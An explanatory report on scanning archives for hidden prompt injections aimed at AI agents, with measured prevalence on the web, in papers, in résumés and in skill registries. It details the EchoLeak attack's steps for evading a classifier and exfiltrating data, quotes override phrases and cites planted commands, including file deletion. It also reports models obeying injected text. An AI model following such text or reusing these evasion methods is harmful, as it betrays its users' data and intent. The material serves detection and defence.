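# Scanning stored text for hidden instructions aimed at AI agents

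## What a scan of stored text is for

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for a person. It reads material, picks a next step and acts through tools such as a mail client, a web browser or a command line. Much of the material comes from strangers, including old emails, shared documents and saved web pages, and a stranger can try to control the agent by writing orders into it. Security researchers call such text a prompt injection. It is meant to make the model follow the text's author instead of the model's user. A hidden instruction is a prompt injection planted in stored text that human readers don't see, either because its author concealed it or because they failed to notice it.

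Organisations are now connecting AI agents to mailboxes and document stores that go back many years. Nobody checked the older text for hidden instructions, because no software would have acted on them when the text arrived. Scanning the archive is an obvious remedy, but it is less clear whether a scan would work, since hidden instructions may make up only a few items in a million.

### How an agent comes to obey an email

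A language model receives its user's request and the material it is to work on as one run of text. Microsoft's (2025) account of its own defences describes the usual case, in which someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page and the software joins the page's text to the request. If the page contains a sentence that reads like an order, the model may treat it as part of the request. An email, a shared document or the data that a tool returns can also carry such a sentence. Its author can hide it from people with white text on a white background or with non-printing characters, but it can also work unhidden in a plain text file.

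Programmers met a similar problem decades ago in SQL injection, where text typed into a web form runs as a command to the database behind it. They solved it by making the database keep commands and data apart. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the same solution is not available for language models. His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The model has no separate channel for data. It predicts the next token, roughly a fragment of a word, from all the text before it, including the candidate's instruction. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix this.

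EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and the Office programs, shows that one email can steer a real product. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the account of Aim Labs, the research group that discovered it. When an employee asks Copilot a question, Copilot first fetches relevant passages from that employee's mailbox, files and chats and adds them to the prompt. The attacker only had to send an email, and the victim did not have to click on anything.

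The email was long so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. Retrieval software commonly cuts documents into chunks and fetches the ones closest in meaning to the question, so a short message surfaces for only a few questions. Aim Labs did not know how Copilot's retrieval worked internally, so they divided the email into sections, each headed as a complete guide to some office topic (onboarding, HR questions, leave of absence), and put the same attack instructions under every heading. When an employee later asked about one of these topics, the email was added to Copilot's prompt. Following the instructions, Copilot wrote the most sensitive information in its context into a web address and included an image at that address in its answer. When the browser tried to load the image, its request sent the information to the attacker's server.

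The attack had to get past several safeguards. Copilot stripped external links from its answers but missed a less common way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch other addresses on request. Microsoft also used a classifier to catch prompt injections before they reached the model, and this is the safeguard that matters most for a search of stored text. Aim Labs got past it by wording the email as if the instructions were for the human recipient, with no mention of AI, assistants or Copilot. Aim Labs also asked the "recipient" never to refer to the email, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of its references.

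*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that researchers discovered the attack and told Microsoft about it in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May and the attack was made public in June, with no evidence that anyone had used it in between. The case shows that an email can do this to a widely used product, but not how often criminals try. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a criminal campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed. The emails had a password-protected attachment for the human reader, with the password in the message, and concealed text that could make the reader's AI assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

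### Searching the archive or checking at the moment of reading

The EchoLeak email sat in a mailbox after delivery until a question caused it to be retrieved. Stored text like this is called data at rest. It includes text in mailboxes, document stores, wikis and web archives, but not text on its way to a model. A retrospective scan searches data at rest for items that arrived before the search began. It uses a detector, which is a rule, a trained classifier or a prompted language model that scores text for prompt injection.

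Tools already exist that scan stored files for confidential information. Microsoft's *RM475062* (2025) describes a feature that lets administrators search existing files in SharePoint and OneDrive for sensitive data, including files that have never been scanned before. Microsoft offers a similar search of individual computers, aimed especially at files that nobody has opened or changed for a long time. These tools show that scanning an organisation's old files is routine engineering, but they aren't evidence of how well a detector would recognise an attack.

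The main alternative is inline screening, which checks each piece of text just before an agent reads it. Microsoft has built such a check for coding agents into Defender for Endpoint, its security software for individual computers. It covers the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each response a tool returns. In Microsoft's example, a coding agent fetches a page of project documentation that contains hidden instructions to read a local configuration file and post its contents to an outside address. Defender finds the instructions in the tool's response and blocks the action before any data leaves the computer.

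Mail filters act earlier, on delivery. Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026) announced in July 2026 that Defender for Office 365 would start to detect prompt injections in email and quarantine them as high-confidence phishing. Mail that arrived before then was delivered without this check. For ordinary threats, Microsoft already checks mail again after delivery. Its zero-hour auto purge finds phishing, spam and malware in mailboxes and neutralises them there.

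The main advantage of a retrospective scan is time. An inline check has to finish while the agent waits, and Microsoft stresses how little delay its check adds. A scan of an archive can run for weeks, use a detector far too slow or expensive for live traffic, and leave doubtful items for a person to read. It also covers the whole archive at once, so it can find patterns that no single passage shows. The EchoLeak email repeats the same instructions under one heading after another, which looks odd in the full email, but a check limited to the chunk that matched an employee's question would miss the repetition. The scan can run again whenever researchers describe a new trick or build a better detector.

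Allowing more time for a scan does not help if the detector is designed to find the wrong signs of an attack. An email that passed a classifier on its way to Copilot because it was worded for a human recipient would pass the same classifier in the archive.

A retrospective scan also has less context than an inline check, which applies to a particular agent doing a particular task with particular tools. The person scanning an archive has only the text, and the same text can be dangerous to one agent and meaningless to another. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam advertisement on the web with hidden text urging AI systems that review adverts to approve it. An agent that sorts invoices would have no adverts to approve. Willison (2025), a programmer commenting on EchoLeak, attributes the danger to a combination of access to private data,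 exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. A scan of stored text can find only the malicious text. The other two are properties of whatever agent later reads the text, and that agent may not exist yet.

By the time a scan finds an instruction, the harm may already have happened. In EchoLeak, the data would have left with Copilot's first answer, and deleting the email the next day would not have brought it back. Some attacks also outlast the text that carried them. Microsoft (2026) observed numerous attempts by companies to plant lasting recommendations in AI assistants. The companies used links that open the assistant with a prompt already filled in, and some of these prompts included instructions meant for the assistant's memory. If someone clicks such a link in an email, deleting the email does not remove the planted memory.

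### Measuring a detector's errors

A detector can miss a hidden instruction or flag a harmless item, and a few standard measures describe how often it makes each error. In an invented example, an archive holds 1,000 documents, 10 of which contain a hidden instruction, and a detector flags 20 documents in total.

| | Contains a hidden instruction | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 12 | 20 |
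| Not flagged | 2 | 978 | 980 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of items in the archive that contain a hidden instruction, here 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. It does not depend on the detector. Recall is the share of items with hidden instructions that the scan flags, 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the scan flags, 12 out of 990, or about 1.2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that contain a hidden instruction, 8 out of 20, or 40%.

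The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both involve the 12 false alarms. The false-positive rate is the share of all harmless documents that were wrongly flagged, which is small. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really contain hidden instructions, which is only 8 of 20. Precision also depends on prevalence, so a figure from one archive does not apply to another where hidden instructions are rarer.

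Most detectors give each item a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold chosen by whoever runs the scan. With a lower threshold, the detector in the example might flag 50 documents, 9 of which actually contain hidden instructions. Recall would rise to 90% and the false-positive rate to about 4%, while precision would drop to 18%. A higher threshold might flag only 5 documents, all of them containing hidden instructions, for perfect precision but 50% recall. The best setting depends on what the scan is for.

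### Three uses, with different demands

The first use is cleaning an archive before anyone connects an agent to it. Microsoft's *Verify Data Protection Readiness for AI Workloads* tells organisations to check their stored data before they switch on Copilot, because any gap in classification, labelling or access control matters more once an AI system starts drawing on the data. The document is about confidential material, but the same timing suits a scan for hidden instructions, because they can't mislead an agent until one is connected.

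Cleaning requires high recall. The EchoLeak attack required only one email, so the two documents that the detector missed in the table could matter more than the eight it caught. How much precision matters depends on what happens to a flagged item. If the organisation deletes it, every false alarm destroys a legitimate record, so someone should read each item first. If the organisation only keeps it out of the agent's reach, a false alarm means the agent loses the answers it could have drawn from that item. In that case, the lower threshold may be worth using to catch one more malicious document, even though it withholds 41 harmless ones.

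Taken to its limit, this reasoning removes the need for a detector. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a rule that stops Copilot from using external email in its answers, and notes that, unlike a filter on delivery, the rule also covers email that has already arrived. In the table's terms, the rule flags every external message. It therefore misses no attack that comes by external email, but Copilot can no longer draw on anything customers or suppliers have emailed. A scan for cleaning is worthwhile only if it keeps most of that mail usable while letting very few attacks through.

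Tracing an incident is a narrower job, in which an investigator looks for the text that made an agent behave strangely. Logs can limit the search to the items the agent opened. Microsoft's audit records for Copilot list the resources it accessed, with a field for whether the system detected a prompt injection in each. Under Microsoft's playbook for AI incidents, as TechInformed summarises it, investigators establish who used the system, when, through which service and what resources it accessed. The list of resources is more useful than the detection field. In EchoLeak, for example, the classifier missed the email, so the field would presumably have shown nothing, and Copilot's answer would not have cited the email either.

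Within that short list, the investigator needs recall close to 100% but can tolerate very poor precision, because reading thirty harmless emails takes an afternoon at most. After finding the hidden instructions, the investigator has to search the whole archive for copies and close variants to learn who else received them. A search for known wording can be very precise, and it should be, because each match may start another investigation.

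The third use is measuring how common hidden instructions are, which is the purpose of published web scans such as *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The scan doesn't have to catch every item, but the researcher needs to know its error rates well enough to correct for them. Multiplying the number of flagged items by the precision gives the number of real finds, and dividing that by the recall allows for the misses. In the table, 20 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8 gives 10, the actual number of documents with hidden instructions. A detector with a recall of 50% would work just as well if the researcher knew that it was 50%. Precision is fairly easy to establish by reading a sample of the flagged items, but recall is much harder because the misses are among the documents that nobody looked at.

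When a scan is used to measure a trend, the detector's exact error rates matter less than whether they stay stable. Google repeated one scan on successive snapshots of a public web archive to see whether malicious instructions were becoming more common. The comparison is valid as long as the detector misses about the same share of those instructions each time, but it becomes unreliable if attackers change their wording between snapshots.

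## Deciding what counts as a find

Google's trend figure covered only instructions that Google judged malicious, so it depends on Google's criteria. Any team running a scan needs a rule for what counts as a find before it can measure anything. Suppose a detector flags a saved web page because of a note telling AI systems not to read it. If the note counts as a hidden instruction, the measured prevalence in the archive goes up. If it doesn't, the false-positive rate goes up instead, although the detector and the archive are the same. The team should settle the rule before it looks at any results, because otherwise it can make its detector look better by counting doubtful items as finds.

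### Google's scan of the public web

Google's scan, published in April 2026, shows how much sorting it takes to decide what counts as a find. The scan used Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold 2–3 billion pages. Most of the pages come from static websites, including blogs, forums and their comment sections. The archive lacks most social media because its crawler skips login walls and sites that forbid crawling. It includes each page's source code as well as its plain text, so a search can find text that a browser would not display.

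In early experiments, most matches were harmless text from research papers, educational blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Google therefore narrowed the matches in three steps. It first searched for common phrases such as "if you are an AI" and variations on "ignore … instructions". It then used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether the passage fit the page's narrative. Finally, people reviewed the results. Google acknowledges that the scan might miss attacks with uncommon wording.

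The instructions that remained ranged from pranks to attempted destruction. One page contained invisible text telling AI systems to change their tone. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* gives "Tweet like a bird" as an example of this kind of instruction. Other sites asked AI systems to add relevant context to their summaries, such as a reminder to check the facts. Some businesses tried to make assistants promote them over their competitors. Some sites told AI systems to keep out, and one tried to lure them to a page that streams endless text. A few instructions were meant to steal data, but the example Google shows was a website author's experiment. Several sites tried to vandalise the computers of people who use AI assistants. One included commands to delete all the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to succeed.

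The malicious category grew by 32% between the November 2025 and February 2026 snapshots. Google did not publish how many pages matched the phrases, survived each step or fell into each category, so the increase could have been from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots, and a snapshot of 3 billion pages is 50% larger than one of 2 billion.

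It is unclear which instructions count as malicious. Google's headings use the word "malicious" only for data theft and destruction, whereas Help Net Security also lists search manipulation and attempts to block AI agents under malicious intent. The figure is some evidence of growth, but it doesn't show how common malicious instructions are.

### A rule built from two questions

A workable rule is to count text as a hidden instruction only if it meets two conditions. It must function as an order to a model, rather than quote, describe or teach such an order, and following it must work against the user of the model that reads it. Khodayari and colleagues applied only the first condition, so they counted copyright notices to AI systems alongside attacks in their scan of 1.2 billion pages.

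Reviewers should consider whether a text would serve much purpose if no AI assistant read it, as well as how it is worded. A rule that flags only text addressed to machines would miss the EchoLeak email, which was worded for a human reader but served little purpose unless an assistant read it.

Concealment doesn't determine whether text counts as a find either. In Unit 42's data, 37.8% of the injections were in plain view on the page, and plenty of concealed text is harmless. Whether text is concealed also depends on where someone looks. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) give the example of a comment in a page's source code, which a browser doesn't display but a reviewer reading the source can see.

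It is harder to decide whether an order works against the user, because the answer depends on what the user asked for. Chang and colleagues imagine a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is a legitimate command if the user has told the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but only content to report if the user wants a summary. Chang and colleagues classify attacks by nine properties, three of which require knowledge of the user's task.

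Some detectors judge text against the user's request, which someone scanning an archive doesn't have. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares text with the request and sorts it into three classes: instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that support it, and text with no relevant instruction. For example, when a grammar tool tells a writing assistant to "simplify complex sentences", the instruction supports the task. The written rules in *AgentWatcher* (2026), a system that monitors agents for prompt injection, also refer to the user, for instance by forbidding extra tasks that depart from the user's intent.

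Reviewers therefore need to imagine a user. A sensible choice is someone who asks an agent to summarise an item or answer a question from it, and who has not told the agent to follow whatever instructions it contains. Reviewers can use a principle from *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark: outside text may guide the agent's work on a task but cannot authorise a departure from it. To apply it, they ask whether this user would object on seeing the instruction and its effect. Some labels will be wrong for real users who want something else, but every reviewer will have the same person in mind.

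### Hard cases

A security tutorial that quotes an attack is not a find. A badly built agent might obey the quoted line, but the author put it there to teach people. Such tutorials are hard negatives, meaning harmless items that resemble attacks. Unit 42's article on web attacks is a trickier example because it opens by telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands in it. This is an instruction to a model, but it is harmless because obeying it protects the user. An attacker could copy this preface, so reviewers still have to read the rest of the page.

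An open notice telling AI agents not to crawl a site is an instruction, but it is harmless and should not count as a find. The agent can tell its user why it stopped, and the user loses only a page whose owner didn't want a machine to read it. There is a case for counting the notice, since a user who wanted a summary may not get one, and Unit 42 classes attempts to stop bots from reading a page as low-severity attacks. The lure to an endless stream of text is a find, because it tricks the agent into wasting the user's time and money.

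Whether a prank counts as a find depends on whether the user still gets a usable answer. Unit 42 found a page with an instruction for AI systems to print the word "cabbage" five million times. That counts because the user asked for something else. An instruction to write a summary in the style of a bird is silly, but few users would call it an attack if the summary is still accurate.

A site's guidance for AI summaries is harmless as long as it adds something relevant. Google agrees, but warns that such guidance could easily turn malicious by adding misinformation or sending people to another site. Harmless and malicious guidance take the same form, so a reviewer has to judge the requested action.

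Promotional text that tells assistants to recommend a firm is a find, even when the firm is respectable. Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. A typical one asked the assistant to summarise an article and to remember the company "as a trusted source". All of them came from real businesses, so a rule that counted only text written by criminals would miss them. Microsoft compares the practice to adware, because both arrive without informed consent and keep promoting a brand. Users who ask for a recommendation want the best product, but these prompts make the assistant favour whoever planted them. An ordinary advertisement that calls a product the best may also sway a model, but it is not a find, because it makes a claim to people and doesn't instruct the assistant to do anything.

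Marketing emails often begin with a line that is hidden in the opened message but appears beside the subject in the inbox. Senders may pad this line with invisible characters to keep the rest of the message out of the preview. Attackers hide text in the same ways, so a detector that relies on signs of concealment may flag many newsletters. A line that only announces a sale is harmless because it contains no instructions for a model.

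Requests between colleagues are the hardest case. Chang and colleagues give the example of an email that says "Please get back to me with the IPO details", which may be a legitimate request if it comes from a colleague and an attack if it comes from anyone else. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in a single clause. In one pair, one email states that company policy has already authorised the recipient's email assistant to send acknowledgements, and the other says an automated reply would be fine.

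Two versions of Meta's detector Prompt Guard were tested with only the emails as input. Given one email that claimed authority and one that didn't, the older version scored the first higher 43% of the time and the newer version 59%, where guessing would give 50%. Whether an agent should reply depended on what its user had asked. When the user had asked only for something like a summary, one Llama model still replied to about half of the emails, including those that claimed no authority.

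A plain request to a person should not count as a find, even if an agent might obey it, because otherwise much of an office's mail would qualify. An email claiming that the agent already has permission is more suspicious. It is a find if the claim is false, but routine administration if the company really has such a policy. Reviewers can't tell which from the text alone, so they need a third label, "undecided", for items that someone who knows the company must settle. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed rule avoids this problem, since a defender who rejects every such claim will also reject true ones.

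An agent's own instruction file consists almost entirely of orders to a model. The user installed it and wants the agent to follow it, so the file is harmless in itself, but the scan can't skip it because an attacker can add to it. Chang and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the attacker took a genuine skill file, a set of instructions for one kind of task, and used invisible characters to add an instruction for Anthropic's Claude to run a command of the attacker's choosing. The rule therefore has to apply to each instruction separately, so that only the added command counts as a find.

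### Checking that reviewers agree

To test whether a rule is clear, two reviewers label the same items without seeing each other's answers. The share of items on which they agree is a poor measure when finds are rare, because two people who call everything harmless agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow written specifications, gives the usual formula:

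κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected if each reviewer assigned labels at random while keeping their own totals for each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two reviewers each mark 10 of 1,000 items as finds, but only 5 of those items are the same. They agree on 990 items, or 99%. Chance alone would give 98.02% agreement (0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01), so kappa is only about 0.49. Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that it tends to occur once one label covers more than 60% of the items. The paper recommends Gwet's AC1, a related measure that is less sensitive to the imbalance and is 0.99 in this example.

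That advice is doubtful for a scan. Each reviewer rejected half of the other's finds. Kappa reflects this disagreement, but AC1 barely does. The two scales also differ, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing their values.

The same thing happens with real labels. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) had two AI models judge whether 6,400 records of other models' reasoning identified a planted claim as manipulation. The judges agreed on 98.8% of the records, with an AC1 of 0.99 and a kappa of 0.56. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 2.0% of the records, two and a half times the 0.8% flagged by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Haiku flagged every record that Gemini did, which suggests that Gemini applied a stricter standard. When Haiku labelled all the records again, it matched its earlier answers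 99.9% of the time, so repeating a scan with the same judge would not have revealed the difference.

People with a clear codebook can do better. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, three annotators reached a kappa of 0.85 on 219 items. They were judging whether an agent had complied with an injection, which is probably easier than judging the purpose of a sentence in an old email. A scan's reviewers should measure their agreement on flagged items, where finds are less rare, and publish how many items each reviewer marked as finds and how many they had in common.

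### One archive under a strict and a broad rule

Even reviewers who agree perfectly will get different results from different rules. The strict rule used above counts only orders that work against the user. A broad rule counts every order to a model. In an invented archive of one million items, a detector flags 300:

| Kind of item | In the archive | Flagged | Strict rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
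| Order that works against the user | 10 | 8 | Find | Find |
| Harmless order to a model | 90 | 72 | Harmless | Find |
| Text that quotes or teaches an attack | 300 | 120 | Harmless | Harmless |
| Everything else | 999,600 | 100 | Harmless | Harmless |

Under the strict rule, prevalence is 10 in a million and precision is 8 out of 300, or about 3%. Under the broad rule, prevalence is 100 in a million and precision is 80 out of 300, or about 27%. False alarms drop from 292 to 220, which lowers the false-positive rate by about a quarter. Recall is 80% under both rules.

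The number of finds in a real scan can depend heavily on what counts as one. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 instructions, of which at most 1,691, or 11%, were meant to promote something, steal data or run destructive commands.

The safest practice is to label each item with the kind of instruction it contains, so that other people can count the finds again under their own rule. The labels also matter when an organisation acts on the results. If it removed every find under the broad rule from an archive, it would delete its agents' own instruction files.

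## How rare hidden instructions are in real archives

Published rates for different kinds of text range from fewer than ten items in a million to one in five. Khodayari and colleagues made the most careful count, in a web scan that used the broad rule. Google published no counts from its scan, so its rate is unknown.

### A count from 1.2 billion web pages

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion pages from 24.8 million websites. They looked for fixed phrases because trained detectors would have needed too many resources at that scale. They gathered examples such as "ignore previous instructions" from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, then swapped in other verbs and nouns to make a list of 3,963 phrases. Their algorithm checks for all the phrases in one pass through the text, but collecting the data still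 took 50 parallel workers about four weeks.

The search produced 27,860 matches on 20,350 pages. Many came from tutorials, code examples and news articles about attacks, so two reviewers sorted them in six steps:

1. They accepted every match in an HTTP header, which is a line that a web server sends along with a page and that browsers don't display.
2. They read a random sample of 1,000 groups of similar matches to learn which harmless kinds kept recurring.
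3. They gave the same labels to other matches with the same surrounding HTML tags, web address parameters and page topic.
4. They sorted what was left by website and topic, and opened representative pages in a browser.
5. They gave priority to concealed text and to phrases such as "if you are an LLM".
6. They read the remaining matches one at a time.

This left 12,075 confirmed instructions on 9,676 pages of 285 websites. The prevalence was about 8 pages per million (9,676 of 1.2 billion pages), and phrase matching had a precision of 43% (12,075 of 27,860 matches).

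The precision figure depends heavily on the first step, which counted 5,408 instructions in headers as confirmed without individual review. Without them, precision drops to 30%, with 6,667 of 22,452 matches real. The reviewers were probably right to accept the headers, since a server has little reason to send a tutorial in a field named "X-AI". But an archive of emails and documents has no such headers, and saved web pages usually lose them, so 30% is the better guide to what phrase matching would achieve there. Prevalence also drops, because the 6,667 instructions outside headers can occupy at most 6,667 pages, or 5.6 per million.

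Most of these instructions don't work well. Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages they came from, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models given plain text. Models given the page's HTML followed them less often, partly because the markup showed that the text was concealed and partly because some pages were too long for the model to process. Plain text matters most for an archive, since software that prepares documents for an agent often strips out the formatting. These instructions were also mass-produced with no particular target, whereas the EchoLeak email was written to defeat one product and worked on it.

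### Why 8 per million is uncertain

Phrase search finds only wordings that someone has already listed. Khodayari and colleagues call their result a lower bound because the search can miss disguised instructions, instructions in languages other than English, and anything inside an image. A website can also show an instruction only to AI agents, so that Common Crawl's crawler never saves it. Nobody knows how many instructions the search missed.

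The search method also affects which kinds of instructions are found. In the combined dataset, 99% of the instructions tell the model to drop its current task, but most of the search phrases describe that kind of order. An instruction worded like the EchoLeak email would not have matched.

The instructions found are also far from independent, because many are copies. Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 instructions from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. These can't improve the prevalence estimate, because the researchers retrieved only pages that already matched a phrase, but they help show the extent of copying. Across all three sources, 54 templates account for 95% of the 15,387 instructions. The most common, an order to return random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 websites. Another, a request for a story about some topic, appears on 1,463 pages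 but only two websites. If the crawler had missed those two sites, the estimate would have been about 7 per million instead of 8.

If all 9,676 pages were independent finds, chance would move the total by only about 2% either way. When finds come in clumps, the margin grows with the square root of the sum of the squared clump sizes. The few websites behind just five of the ten most common templates are enough to widen the margin to roughly 30%. That error is still small compared with the unknown number of misses. Clustering matters more in a smaller archive, where one prolific source can determine the whole result. It can also make a scan look better than it is, because recognising a single template can add hundreds of finds.

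Of the 999 websites with at least one match, only 285 (29%) had a confirmed instruction.

The total of 8 per million also combines instructions from different kinds of authors. Website operators wrote 81% of the confirmed instructions themselves. Outside contributors, such as employers advertising jobs, accounted for 2,058 pages, and people commenting on forums, blogs and social media accounted for another 127. A mailbox consists largely of text from outsiders, so the closer comparison is the outsiders' share of the web total, about 1.8 pages per million. This comparison is still rough, because most web pages don't let outsiders write anything.

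Instructions meant to promote something, steal data or run destructive commands appear on at most 1,408 pages in the combined dataset, or 1.2 per million pages. Much of the rest consists of orders to produce nonsense, notices about copyright or personal data, and tests meant to expose bots.

### Rates in other kinds of text

Some researchers hide instructions in their papers, hoping reviewers will give them to an AI model. Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 such papers on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, through web searches for phrases like "GIVE A POSITIVE REVIEW". ArXiv holds more than 2.9 million papers, according to Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026), so the rate is about 6 per million. But most of those papers are too old to contain a message for an AI reviewer. Authors add over 20,000 papers a month, so if all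 18 had appeared within a single year, that year's rate would be up to 75 per million.

Even that could be far too low, because Lin searched for known phrases and did not scan the archive. Authors also hide the evidence by removing the prompt from later versions. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes papers where the prompt remained visible only because arXiv keeps every version. More than a year after Lin's search, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) still cited the same 18 papers.

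In *PhantomLint*, Murray (2025) scanned all 3,257 papers accepted by the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). His tool looks for suspicious phrases and then compares the stored text with what is visible on the page. It flagged three papers, all false alarms. He chose this conference because its organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers. The papers' authors may have removed the prompts before the final versions went online, or the tool, which matches text against ten sample phrases, may have missed them. Even a perfect detector would find nothing in a sample of this size one time in twenty if the true rate were about 900 papers per million.

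Hidden instructions are much more common in job applications. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jia, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over 196,682 résumés and flagged 2,030, about 1%. The rate was similar in their two datasets, at 1.19% and 0.91%. The detector's precision in their tests was 86.1%, which suggests that about 1,750 of the flagged résumés, or 0.9% of the total, did contain hidden instructions, not counting any the detector missed. The résumés came from the hiring platform hireEZ and date from July 2019 to December 2025, according to Kingery (2026) in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*. The numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025, so the current rate is probably above the average.

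Some of these finds would not count as hidden instructions under the definition used here. Kingery's description of the study includes invisible keywords as well as instructions, and a list of skills in white text makes a claim about the applicant without telling a model to do anything. Applicants have good reason to prefer such claims, since *ResumeShield* (2026) notes that invented qualifications can work more reliably than instructions because many hiring systems sort a résumé into fields before scoring it. The share of résumés with actual instructions could therefore be well below 1%.

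Companies' own figures have the same problem. Entrepreneur reports that the hiring platform Greenhouse found white text in 1% of the résumés it processed in the first half of 2025. The staffing company ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, but it told The Independent that the share among all its résumés is probably a "single digit percentage".

The rate is higher still on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), by Riegler and Gautam of Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, counted 506 posts with prompt injections among 19,802 from the site's first days, or 2.6%. One account wrote 60 posts, 59 of them duplicates, that asked any agent reading them to upvote the post and follow another account. Riegler and Gautam don't explain how they checked the 506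 posts. Simula's later *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* reports that manipulation dominated at first and that spam and cryptocurrency posts increased afterwards, so the opening days may be a poor guide to later months.

A larger study of Moltbook by 10a Labs, reprinted with commentary in *No Agent's Land*, classed 3,378 of 228,684 posts (1.5%) as malicious. A security expert reviewed the posts that an AI classifier had put in this category, which includes scams and malware as well as prompt injection. The study also found two spam campaigns, one of which reached about 5,000 posts in one minute. A burst like that can raise or lower the measured rate, depending on whether the posts count as malicious.

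Skill registries are public catalogues of instruction files and scripts that users install to teach an agent a task. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. It also cites a Cisco report that a single campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills in the ClawHub registry, roughly 20% of its contents. A malicious skill may attack through its scripts as well as its text, so neither figure measures how common hidden instructions are.

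The measured rate depends heavily on the standard of proof. On one registry, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started with 25,187 skills, marked 814 as suspicious and confirmed 21 by observing their behaviour. The rate is 3.2% counting every suspicious skill and 0.08% counting only the confirmed ones. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 highly malicious skills in a copy of ClawHub, far fewer than Cisco's 800, but the researchers did not have time to review everything their detectors had flagged. They counted republished copies of a skill separately. *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 skills across seven registries, and manual review confirmed 400 of them.

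The available reports don't show how common hidden instructions are in corporate email. Microsoft did not publish how many emails it searched to find 50 promotional prompts, and Barracuda did not give the size of the phishing campaign it reported. Murray collected 119 real documents containing prompts, including one email from a public mailing archive. He found most of them by searching for the prompts, so the collection can't show how common they are either.

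| Text | Finds | Per million | Method | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | 9,676 of 1.2 billion | 8 | Phrase search and review (Khodayari and colleagues) | Too low, as it finds only known wordings; a few sites supply many finds |
| ArXiv papers | 18 of 2.9 million | 6 | Targeted web searches (Lin) | Far too low for recent papers |
| Accepted ICML 2025 papers | 0 of 3,257 | 0 | Scan for concealed phrases (Murray) | Too low if authors cleaned their final versions |
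| Résumés on hireEZ | 2,030 of 196,682 | 10,300 | Automated detector (Zhang and colleagues) | Too high for orders, as keywords count; misses pull the other way |
| Résumés on Greenhouse | 1% of those processed in half a year | 10,000 | Company's own count (Entrepreneur) | Too high, as white text need not be an order |
| Moltbook, first days | 506 of 19,802 | 25,600 | Not explained (Riegler and Gautam) | Probably too high for later months; includes duplicates |
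| Moltbook, 17 days | 3,378 of 228,684 | 14,800 | AI classifier and expert review (*No Agent's Land*) | Too high for injections, as scams and malware count |
| Agent skills, public registries | 157 of 98,380 | 1,600 | Confirmed by behaviour (*SKILLLITE*) | Includes harmful code; omits unconfirmed cases |
| Agent skills, ClawHub | Over 800, roughly 20% | 200,000 | Cisco's report on one campaign (*SKILLLITE*) | Reflects one attacker's bulk uploads |
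| Corporate email | 50 prompts, total unknown | Unknown | Microsoft's review of AI-related links | Covers only one kind of prompt |

### Why the rates differ so much

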